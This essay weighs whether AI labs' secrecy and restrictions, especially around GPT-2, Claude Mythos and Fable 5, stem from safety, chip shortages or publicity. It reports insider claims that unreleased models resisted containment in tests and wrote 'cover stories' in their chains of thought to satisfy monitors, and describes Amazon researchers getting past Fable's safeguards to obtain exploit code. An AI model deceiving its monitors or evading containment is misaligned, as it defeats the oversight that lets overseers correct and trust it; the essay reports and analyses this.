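Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly in September 2026. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, added that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

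Coxon insisted that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before his shares would have vested (become his to keep). He no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, although he still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

His resignation is good evidence of his own belief and weaker evidence about his employer. Four months is a short time, and he told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared it would have to cut corners later. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. This sounds like a first-hand account of motivated reasoning.

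Others share Coxon's fears. Mills's November report on unreleased models drew on more than two dozen sources, who described systems that were hard or impossible to contain in tests, and some that wrote a "cover story" in their chains of thought to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

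Readers can't check what an unnamed source knows or wants, and the same problem applies to the anonymous claims that scarce computing capacity limited access to Claude Mythos. Still, two dozen people are harder to dismiss than one, and their complaints about executives don't sound like something a press office would arrange. Both companies replied on the record. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security.

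### What shareholdings do to testimony

Employees of frontier labs often own shares in them, and Musk's lawyers used this against witnesses. Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, had to tell the court that his stake was worth more than $50 million. Heath reports that Sutskever's vested shares were worth $4 billion in November 2023.

Whether a financial stake makes someone exaggerate danger depends on what they claim. A shareholder may gain if investors hear that a model is astonishingly powerful. But a shareholder who says the company can never safely sell the model threatens the company's revenue, so that claim is more credible. Even then, the incentive isn't entirely clear, because Mills reports that some people want to keep the strongest models inside the companies and give outsiders access through products for business, science and other fields. That would protect much of the revenue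 and keep the models away from rivals.

Sutskever's conduct shows that a person's shareholding may reveal little about their motives. Despite his $4 billion in shares, he supported firing Altman in November 2023, which would be strange if he cared only about their value. He testified that he then changed his mind because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed". Saving the company would have protected both its mission and his fortune, so either motive could explain the reversal.

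Beliefs are easier to trust when people expressed them before they had much to gain. Achiam testified that in 2018 he challenged Musk at a staff meeting over a plan to race towards human-level AI, and that Musk called him a jackass. According to KTVU, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, later gave Achiam a golden jackass trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021, so his concern about racing did not begin as a way to sell Claude. But this is Achiam's recollection, and it doesn't show why Amodei kept any particular secret in 2026.

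### From what staff believe to what a company decides

A lab can employ hundreds of sincerely worried people and still keep a secret for commercial reasons. AI labs attract people who fear AI, so outsiders should expect to find such people there whatever motivates the executives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of a lab's staff being sincerely worried is 0.9 if the lab is secretive for safety and 0.75 if it is secretive for profit. The likelihood ratio is only 1.2, so finding that the staff are worried hardly changes the odds that safety is the motive.

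Several people may also approve the same decision for different reasons. A safety researcher may want to withhold a method because criminals could use it, a product manager because competitors could, and a lawyer because it would reveal where the data came from. Each can describe their own motive honestly, so to find the company's motive, an outsider has to ask whose objection would have been enough on its own to stop publication.

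The most useful employees are therefore those who took part in the decision or saw what happened when safety and profit conflicted. The staff who spoke to Mills described a fear of how such a conflict would end, not one they had seen. For GPT-4, the best record would be of the discussion in which OpenAI's managers chose what to leave out of the technical report, including any disputes over whether to publish particular details. Sutskever's interview is the closest substitute so far.

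### What employees are not free to say

Confidentiality agreements are normal in technology companies. OpenAI's first job offers, in November 2015, came with one. But an employee who thinks a secret is harmless usually can't prove it without revealing the secret.

Non-disparagement terms go further, because they bar even criticism that reveals nothing confidential. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. After the report Altman apologised, and OpenAI said it would release former staff from the promise. That summer, Anthropic acknowledged that it had used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements and said it was removing them.

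Whistleblower law protects only some of the disclosures that could show why a lab keeps secrets. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or within the company. It doesn't give them a general right to tell the press, so they could report a serious hazard without the public learning of it. An employee whose only concern is that the lab calls ordinary trade secrets dangerous may have no protection.

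The silence of former employees is therefore weak evidence that a lab is honest. Those who do speak aren't typical. Someone who thinks the technology could kill everyone has a strong reason to resign publicly, while someone who finds the company's warnings overblown can take another job without saying anything. Outsiders probably hear disproportionately from frightened employees, which makes a lab's staff look more united about the danger than they are.

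### Who chooses the documents

Lawsuits produce records that nobody would have published voluntarily, but the parties choose which ones to emphasise. Before the trial, Axios' *Musk vs. Altman is about what we don't already know* (2026) argued that the important question was whether either side could expose damaging information about the other. OpenAI's lawyers used private messages to portray Musk as power-hungry, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

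OpenAI's handling of Sutskever's email is a small example. In a March 2024 blog post, OpenAI (2024) quoted his line about not sharing the science to show that Musk had accepted future secrecy. The quotation ended with an ellipsis just before the remark about recruitment. OpenAI also released the full email, but someone who read only the main text would have missed that remark, the least flattering part. That December, OpenAI published more of the founders' messages in a post that ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes as meant to show its side of the story.

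Redactions can also change a record's meaning. In the version of the exchange in *OpenAI Email Archives*, black bars cover the name of the person who warned Musk against openness. Readers can follow the argument but can't tell that it came from the head of OpenAI's main rival.

Opposing sides correct some of this selection, because each has a reason to publish what the other leaves out. They don't correct it where both would prefer silence. Musk and Altman both run AI companies that keep their best models closed, so neither had much to gain from a close inquiry into how such companies use safety to justify secrecy. Journalists then make their own selection, as Heath did when he picked highlights from thousands of pages that included only partial depositions.

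The lawsuit also exposed the internal records of only one company, OpenAI. Nobody has forced Anthropic or Google DeepMind to publish a decade of their founders' emails, so OpenAI may look more calculating than they do only because outsiders have read its messages. Comparing the labs fairly would require similar records from each, covering the same kind of decision. Executives across the industry may write less candidly in future, now that they have seen a private journal read out in court.

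## Two models called too dangerous to release: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

Critics accused OpenAI in 2019 of advertising GPT-2 by calling it dangerous, and they made the same charge against Anthropic over Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark worked at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2 and later helped found Anthropic, so critics of Mythos could say they had heard this warning before.

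### GPT-2's staged release

GPT-2 could continue a short prompt with a page of plausible English. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI released a much smaller version of the model and a paper about GPT-2, but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version, along with the training data and code. OpenAI worried that people would use the model for fake news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure it was right. The phrase "too dangerous to release" came mostly from newspapers.

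Many researchers objected. Anima Anandkumar, who worked at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear while making its work hard to reproduce. Others pointed out that anyone with enough money for computing could rebuild the model from the paper. Two recent graduates of Brown University did so in August, using about $50,000 of cloud computing.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. Before the full release, it shared the model with outside research groups, one of which found that extremists could train it to write propaganda. In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, only some talk of using the model for spam and phishing.

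A commercial motive poorly explains why OpenAI initially withheld the full GPT-2 model. The company had no product to protect in 2019 and launched its first in June 2020. It also let everyone download the full model four months after Microsoft invested $1 billion, when a lab guarding its future business would have kept it private. A chip shortage can't explain the delay either, because people who download a model run it on their own machines.

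Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive. In March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, so it stood to benefit from attention. The full release in November is weak evidence of sincerity. If a lab worried about misuse would have released the model by then with probability 0.7, and a lab that wanted publicity and had already got it would have done so with probability 0.5, the likelihood ratio is only 1.4. Sutskever's January 2016 email is better evidence, because he predicted three years before GPT-2 that OpenAI would share less for safety reasons. OpenAI was probably sincere and overestimated what GPT-2 could do.

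### How Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview

A data leak revealed Mythos before Anthropic announced it, and Fortune reported the model's existence in March (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic therefore couldn't withhold the model secretly, and doing so would have been the clearest evidence against a publicity motive.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. It said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and had already found thousands that the software's makers didn't know about. Anthropic gave access to members of a new programme instead of selling the model to everyone. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and mentions over 40 other organisations that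 build or maintain critical software. Members were to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had similar tools.

Participants paid $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits towards these bills and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. LLM Stats, a website that compares models, reports that Anthropic's safety framework did not require the restriction. Anthropic chose to restrict access because of the model's hacking abilities.

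Lowenkron and Anderson report in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that a small group from a private online forum got into Mythos on the day of the announcement, despite the restriction. This weakens the claim that Anthropic kept the model from people who might misuse it, but it reveals little about whether Anthropic was trying to.

Some critics dismissed the restriction as a public relations exercise. Ben Thompson, the Stratechery analyst, called Anthropic's approach to announcements "disaster-porn-as-marketing-tool" and compared the company to the boy who cried wolf. He added that the wolf does eventually come in the fable, and he supported using Mythos to fix software.

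Glasswing brought Anthropic attention and the support of well-known companies for its warning. On an earnings call in April, Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorganChase, had played down the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. At an Anthropic event in New York in May, he called the risk "very high" and said Anthropic had done the right thing, according to American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'*. Dimon's bank had early access to the model, so he knew more than most people but wasn't a neutral witness.

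### What independent tests found

An advertisement can exaggerate freely if nobody checks it. Anthropic let AISI test Mythos Preview before its release, and AISI published the results.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* uses "capture-the-flag" exercises as its simpler tests. In these, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which it thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

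AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and lacked common defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, based on industrial control systems. But its results were still improving when it reached AISI's limit on computing, so an attacker with a larger computing budget might do better.

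AISI repeated the tests in May with a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested.

With only ten attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. A model with a true success rate of 45% would finish three times or fewer in about a quarter of such tests, and six times or more in another quarter. However, the newer version's success in the industrial simulation makes a real improvement more likely.

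GPT-5.5's score encouraged sceptics, because OpenAI had released that model widely and no disaster followed. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found that some of these comparisons used the earlier version of Mythos, which was weaker than the one Anthropic's partners had received. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. On that scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The Mythos estimate is rough, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

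The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI reports that 21 organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But people were also spending much more on looking, with up to $100 million in credits available. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier AI tools had.

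Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* makes the best-known case that cheaper models could do similar work. Fort's company, AISLE, gave small open-weight and other inexpensive models pieces of code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Eight models examined one of these pieces, and all of them recognised the flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. But AISLE had already picked out the relevant code, which is a big part of finding flaws in a large program. Most of the models that AISLE retested also reported the flaw in a repaired version of the code, and such false alarms would make them tiresome to use. Fort acknowledges that the tests don't show open models finding and exploiting such flaws unaided. AISLE also sells a security system that works with many models, so it benefits if customers believe they don't need Mythos.

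The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 in tests by XBOW, a company that tests its customers' security. XBOW also found that GPT-5.5 often matched or beat Mythos Preview for less money when allowed to work for longer.

Anthropic therefore had a real advance to announce, especially in building attacks, though some commentators overstated its advance in finding flaws. This is mild evidence that the warning was not purely promotional, because a lab that wanted attention would be more likely to exaggerate. The evidence is only mild because such a lab would also be most eager to announce a model that really was impressive.

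### Whether Anthropic had enough chips

A different explanation is a shortage of computing capacity, which the Financial Times reported was holding back a wider release of Mythos. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* sets out the reasoning. A chip that serves one customer can't serve another at the same time. Anthropic was already struggling to serve its existing models, and users were complaining that Claude had become worse. Offering a larger model to subscribers who pay a flat fee however much they use it would have made the shortage worse. It made business sense to sell Mythos to a limited number of companies that could pay a lot.

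OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, promoted the same explanation in a memo to some of its investors in the week of the Mythos announcement. According to Ghaffary's *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic*, OpenAI put its own 2025 capacity at 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic's at 1.4, and suggested that a shortage might have influenced the decision to limit Mythos. OpenAI cited Thompson for this, so the memo isn't a second source. OpenAI was also trying to persuade investors that its enormous spending on data centres had been wise. Ghaffary reports independently of the memo that Anthropic had struggled at times to keep its services online.

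At the end of April the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to give roughly 70 more companies and organisations access to Mythos. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials shared the concern about computing power and feared Anthropic could not serve the new users without slowing the government's own use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

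Amodei went further at the New York event on 5 May, calling the worry a "straight misconception". He said Mythos used a very small part of Anthropic's computing power, which the company could increase three or ten times without difficulty.

Amodei made this denial when asked whether companies and the government could all use Mythos to look for flaws, so it doesn't cover a release to all of Anthropic's users. Ten times the computing power that about 50 organisations use might be enough for 500, but Anthropic has hundreds of millions of users. Amodei and Thompson could both be right if Anthropic had plenty of chips for more vetted partners but too few for everyone.

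The attempt to add 70 organisations is better evidence than the denial, because a lab that kept the list short for lack of chips would be unlikely to try to more than double it within a month. A lack of chips may still explain why subscribers didn't get Mythos in April.

Anthropic's pricing also suggests that a chip shortage was not its main reason for restricting Mythos. Companies that run short of something usually charge more for it. Anthropic could have offered Mythos to any business willing to pay $125 per million output tokens, or $500, and let the price limit demand. Instead it turned away customers who might have paid and set aside $100 million in credits for those it had chosen. At the full price of $125, those credits buy 800 billion output tokens, which a company worried mainly about chips would be unlikely to give away.

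Still, a shortage would make the restriction weaker evidence of sincerity. Anthropic could use the chips it didn't need for Mythos to serve other paying customers, so it gave up only the difference between what it would have earned from a general release and what those chips earned elsewhere. If the shortage was severe, this sacrifice may have been small.

### What the release of Fable 5 reveals

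Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, two months after calling models of this kind too risky for general use. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Nolan that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* notes that when Anthropic first previewed these models, it said wider access would depend on better safeguards. Because Anthropic set that condition before it had a public product to sell, Penn's explanation is less likely to be an excuse made up afterwards.

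Anthropic had done some work to meet it. In the month before the launch, it doubled the staff working on the safeguards. It also paid outside hackers to look for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden uses, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. AISI made progress towards one in a brief test, which Anthropic reported in its launch announcement, but it still released the model. Amodei had said in May that only a small fraction of the flaws Mythos had found had been repaired. The release therefore relied on the safeguards holding, and a lab with no commercial pressure might have waited longer.

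The launch also confirmed that chips were scarce. Anthropic planned to include Fable in its subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge for it separately until it had enough capacity. In July it made Fable a permanent part of its more expensive plans. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes this to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and wonders whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to free up computing power. Anthropic's capacity for a product depends partly on how else it wants to use its chips.

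But a shortage of chips can't explain why Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and limited Mythos 5 to vetted organisations. The two were the same model at the same price, except that Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. In November, Mythos cost even less, but only vetted security teams and life scientists could use it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

As a third reason for keeping Mythos Preview from the public, Thompson suggested that competitors couldn't distil a model they couldn't use, so restricting access would have protected Anthropic's prices from cheap copies. Anthropic may well have welcomed that protection, but fear of copying doesn't explain why it kept the hacking abilities back. In June it released Fable to the public with a safeguard against distillation, even though competitors could learn as much from Fable's answers as from those of Mythos on most subjects.

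### The government's suspension order

On Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards, PBS reported. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

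Anthropic complied but publicly objected the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the danger. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. Fable had found a few minor flaws this way, and Anthropic said other public models could find them without any trick.

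The suspension of Fable lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these were more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and customers got it back the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the investigation's findings. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new safeguard that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time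 but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and help from its staff in testing them.

These were Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic reports that CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, but CAISI did not publish an assessment. The government's decision to restore the models is consistent with Anthropic's account, but also with a negotiation in which Anthropic got its product back by offering more cooperation.

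### Why a lab that warned of danger contested the order

In his June Stratechery essay, Thompson asks why Anthropic would release Fable at all if Mythos is so dangerous, and why it would fight a government that is doing what Anthropic claims to want. He treats this as the cynics' best point.

Part of the answer is that the government had banned something other than what Anthropic had warned about. In April Anthropic said that the model's hacking abilities were dangerous without strong safeguards. In June it claimed that Fable's safeguards kept those abilities out of reach and that Amazon's technique hadn't exposed them. Anthropic could believe both, and so object to the ban without taking back its warning.

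The claims made in Anthropic's defence about weaker models seem to conflict but can be reconciled. In April, critics said that cheap models could match Mythos, and Anthropic's supporters disagreed. In June, Anthropic itself insisted that cheap models could match what Amazon had got out of Fable. But Mythos stood out most in building difficult attacks, and Amazon's single demonstration was evidently an easy one. If every model Anthropic tested could produce it, the demonstration was no evidence that the dangerous abilities had escaped.

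Anthropic also objected to how the government had made the decision. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Five weeks earlier, in New York, Amodei had already criticised the existing arrangement as "a bit of an ad hoc process" that lacked consistency. He had also argued against an agency that approves models the way the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, so it isn't clear how much power to block a release he would have accepted.

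Anthropic had reason enough to object on commercial grounds, because the order took its best product away from all its customers while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It argued, among other things, that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new releases by frontier labs. That is a strong objection for a business, but a weaker one for a company that believes the technology may be moving too fast.

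Bove also relays a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Amodei resisted. His resistance is more informative than the public protest. A lab that put safety first might have taken the model down for a few days while it checked the report from Amazon, a main investor that was unlikely to want to harm it. But if Anthropic had already reproduced the results with weaker models, a withdrawal would have protected nobody. Outsiders don't know the order of these events, which would matter in judging Anthropic's response.

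The protest does little to show which explanation for April's restriction is right, because a lab would have objected to losing its main product whether it had feared misuse, been short of chips or wanted attention. Anthropic played down what Fable had done when an official ban had just drawn attention to the model's power, which counts slightly against a publicity motive. But even a lab that wanted publicity would have preferred to have its customers back.

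### Scoring safety, capacity and publicity

The table gives the probability of each observation under each of three possible main reasons for restricting Mythos Preview in April. These probabilities are guesses, and readers who disagree can substitute their own. The last column gives the final probability of a safety motive if we leave that observation out.

| Observation | Safety | Capacity | Publicity | Safety motive without it |
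|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic chooses organisations that maintain important software and offers them credits | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 65% |
| AISI finds a clear advance in hacking ability | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 67% |
| Unreliable service and limits on subscriptions point to a shortage of chips | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 76% |
| Anthropic tries to add about 70 organisations in April | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 68% |
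| Anthropic denies that chips are the limit | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 74% |
| Anthropic opens Fable 5 to everyone but keeps Mythos 5 for vetted users | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 54% |
| Anthropic contests the suspension order | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 74% |

We give each explanation a starting probability of one third, multiply the numbers in each column, and divide each product by the sum of all three. The resulting probabilities are 74% for safety, 17% for publicity and 9% for capacity.

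The denial and the protest don't change the estimates, because Anthropic would have been equally likely to make them under any of the three explanations. The different treatment of Fable and Mythos has the largest effect. Without it, the safety explanation falls to 54% and the capacity explanation rises to 24%. AISI's results change the estimates only modestly.

However, the treatment of Fable and Mythos is weak evidence of the motive for the April restriction, because it dates from June. Anthropic could have held the model back in April because it lacked chips, then kept part of it closed in June because it had come to see the danger or because the government wanted it closed. If we allow for this by raising the probability of the June treatment under the capacity explanation from 0.2 to 0.6, the capacity explanation ends at 24% and the safety explanation at 62%.

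A sceptic who starts by giving publicity a 60% chance and the other two motives 20% each ends with 55% for safety and 38% for publicity. These observations should make a confident cynic less sure, but they don't prove the cynic wrong. The calculation also gives too much weight to Anthropic's choice of partners and its later attempt to add more, because it counts them separately although both came from the same programme.

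The table also separates safety from capacity, though Anthropic may have acted on both. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who later criticised Fable's covert limits, thought that both mattered, and this fits the record better than any single explanation. Anthropic has kept the unrestricted model from the public ever since, and would probably have done so even with unlimited chips. If the model had been harmless, Anthropic would probably have sold Mythos in April to businesses that pay by the token and made subscribers wait, much as it later planned to do with Fable. If so, the danger explains why most businesses couldn't buy Mythos at any price, while either the danger or the shortage of chips would have been enough to keep it from ordinary subscribers.

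A desire for publicity is also compatible with these explanations, since a company can restrict a model out of fear and then use the announcement to get attention. Anthropic could have announced Glasswing more quietly, though the March leak meant people would have talked about the model anyway, and software makers needed some warning that they would soon have more flaws to fix.

Anthropic's plans for its chips in March 2026 would be better evidence of its motives than any of its public statements. If the company had reserved enough capacity to sell Mythos generally and then cancelled the release after seeing what the model could do, a lack of capacity would not explain the decision. If it had never reserved any, its managers may not have had to choose between safety and sales.

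## Whether calls for regulation are meant to shut out rivals

People are more suspicious when a lab asks for a law than when it restricts its own model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, because a law would also restrict the lab's competitors. Critics charge that frontier labs want a regulatory moat, meaning rules that protect established firms because newcomers or open-weight rivals find them harder to meet.

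David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, has been the most forceful in accusing AI labs of using calls for regulation to shut out rivals. In October 2025 he wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means companies bend regulation to their own advantage. Olson reports that Sacks and another venture capitalist, Bill Gurley, have argued several times that a slowdown brokered by the frontier labs could preserve those labs' lead.

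Advocates of open weights have more to fear from regulation. Suppose a lab justifies keeping its own weights secret by warning that powerful models are too dangerous to publish. It then supports a law that makes every developer monitor its users, withdraw a dangerous model on demand and guard its weights against theft. A lab that sells online access to its models can do all of this, but a developer that lets anyone download its models can't. The warning that justified the lab's secrecy would then also have helped to outlaw its cheapest competition.

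### How a law can raise a company's profits

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described the mechanism in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A firm can drive out competitors by cutting its prices, but it loses money while it waits for them to fail. Raising their costs, for example by lobbying for regulation, avoids that loss. It works even if the competitors survive, because they have to charge more. The firm can profit even if its own costs go up too, roughly as long as

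rise in the price it can charge > rise in its own cost per unit

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab sells 2 billion units of AI output a year. A safety law raises the lab's cost by 5 cents per unit and its small rivals' costs by $1 per unit. The rivals raise their prices, so the lab can charge 40 cents more without losing customers. It gains 35 cents per unit, or $700 million a year. But if the law exempts those rivals, their prices stay the same, and the lab loses 5 cents per unit, or $100 million a year.

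Fixed costs are especially useful for shutting out smaller rivals. A $10 million audit takes 0.05% of the revenue of a lab that earns $20 billion, but 20% for a start-up that earns $50 million.

Another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained in 1983 how such laws get passed. American Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, profited from the same bans because legal shops had to close. In AI, a single company or person can have both the moral and the commercial motive.

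Bootleggers and Baptists may agree on a law but disagree on its details, so the details are the best evidence of motive. In the late 1970s, US clean-air rules pushed new coal power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal from the West. Simply limiting the sulphur that left the chimney would have been cheaper, but miners of high-sulphur coal in the East preferred scrubbers because a limit alone would have led their customers to buy Western coal.

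AI law allows a similar choice. Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights. If it removed enough, it could comply with a rule against releasing models that are highly capable at cyberattacks, but not with a rule requiring it to monitor every user.

### What each kind of lab would want

| Part of a law | A lab seeking a moat | A lab worried about harm |
|---|---|---|
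| Who must comply | Firms small enough to suffer from the cost | Whoever builds a dangerous model, with help for small firms |
| Licences and audits | Expensive ones, with a fixed cost per company | Ones that cost more as the danger grows |
| Open weights | A ban, or duties that only a closed lab can perform | Permission to publish if tests show the model is safe enough |
| The lab's own secrets | Publication of safety policies, with wide exemptions for trade secrets | Access to whatever bears on the danger, for inspectors it doesn't choose |
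| The order of the race | Every lab slows down, so the leader stays ahead | The leader slows down at least as much as the others |

The row on open weights is the least useful for telling the motives apart. No one can withdraw a model once its weights are published, so a lab that is sincerely afraid might want strict limits on open weights, as might a lab trying to shut out rivals. The row on the lab's own secrets is more useful, because a law can address nearly any danger without letting the companies that asked for it hide the evidence.

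Companies may also want as little regulation as possible. Critics often conflate this commercial motive with the desire to shut out rivals, but the two lead to opposite kinds of lobbying.

### SB 1047 and SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Developers would have needed a safety plan, outside audits and a way to shut down models under their control. Supporters of open weights feared that developers would be liable for what other people did with a published model.

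OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked legislators to remove a proposed state agency and most penalties for poor precautions that had not yet caused harm. After legislators made many of the changes it wanted, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, partly because it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous, which is nearly the opposite of the complaint that regulation shuts out smaller rivals.

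A lab that wanted to shut out rivals would have had little reason to remove the agency, because dealing with regulators is a fixed cost that large companies bear easily. Anthropic's changes lowered the cost of compliance for everyone. They are consistent with either a sincere preference for light but real rules or a wish to look responsible without spending much.

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates. These companies must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. They must also send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller developers above the computing threshold have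 lighter duties.

Few start-ups come near that threshold. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ FLOPs cost about $140 million. The law also doesn't forbid anyone from publishing model weights.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, arguing that without it labs might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It wanted a "level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". Anthropic already published most of what the law requires, so the law added little to its costs and more to those of competitors that published less. This resembles the strategy Salop and Scheffman described, in which a firm gains by raising its rivals' costs. But those competitors were other very large companies, and writing a few reports doesn't raise their costs enough to change the price of AI.

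SB 53 also lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of redaction and justify it, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. A lab can therefore comply without revealing its training methods. But if labs have to choose between "trade secret" and "public safety" for each redaction, outsiders will gradually get a record of which reason each lab gives for which redactions.

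OpenAI did not endorse the bill. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or had a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI had done both, so the change would have saved it work, but it would not have helped a new company that had done neither.

### OpenAI in Washington and Brussels

In May 2023 Sam Altman told US senators that a new agency should license AI efforts above a certain level of ability. This proposal best fits the charge that AI labs seek regulation to shut out rivals, because licences are the classic barrier to entry and OpenAI was then the leader. Altman also said the rules should not hold back smaller companies and open-source developers.

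A month later, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. In a 2022 paper for officials, OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, a label that would have brought heavy legal requirements. A lab that wanted regulation to shut out rivals might have welcomed those requirements, but OpenAI wrote the paper before ChatGPT, when it was small and Google would have found them easier to meet. By May 2025, Altman was telling the Senate that requiring government approval before releasing models would be "disastrous".

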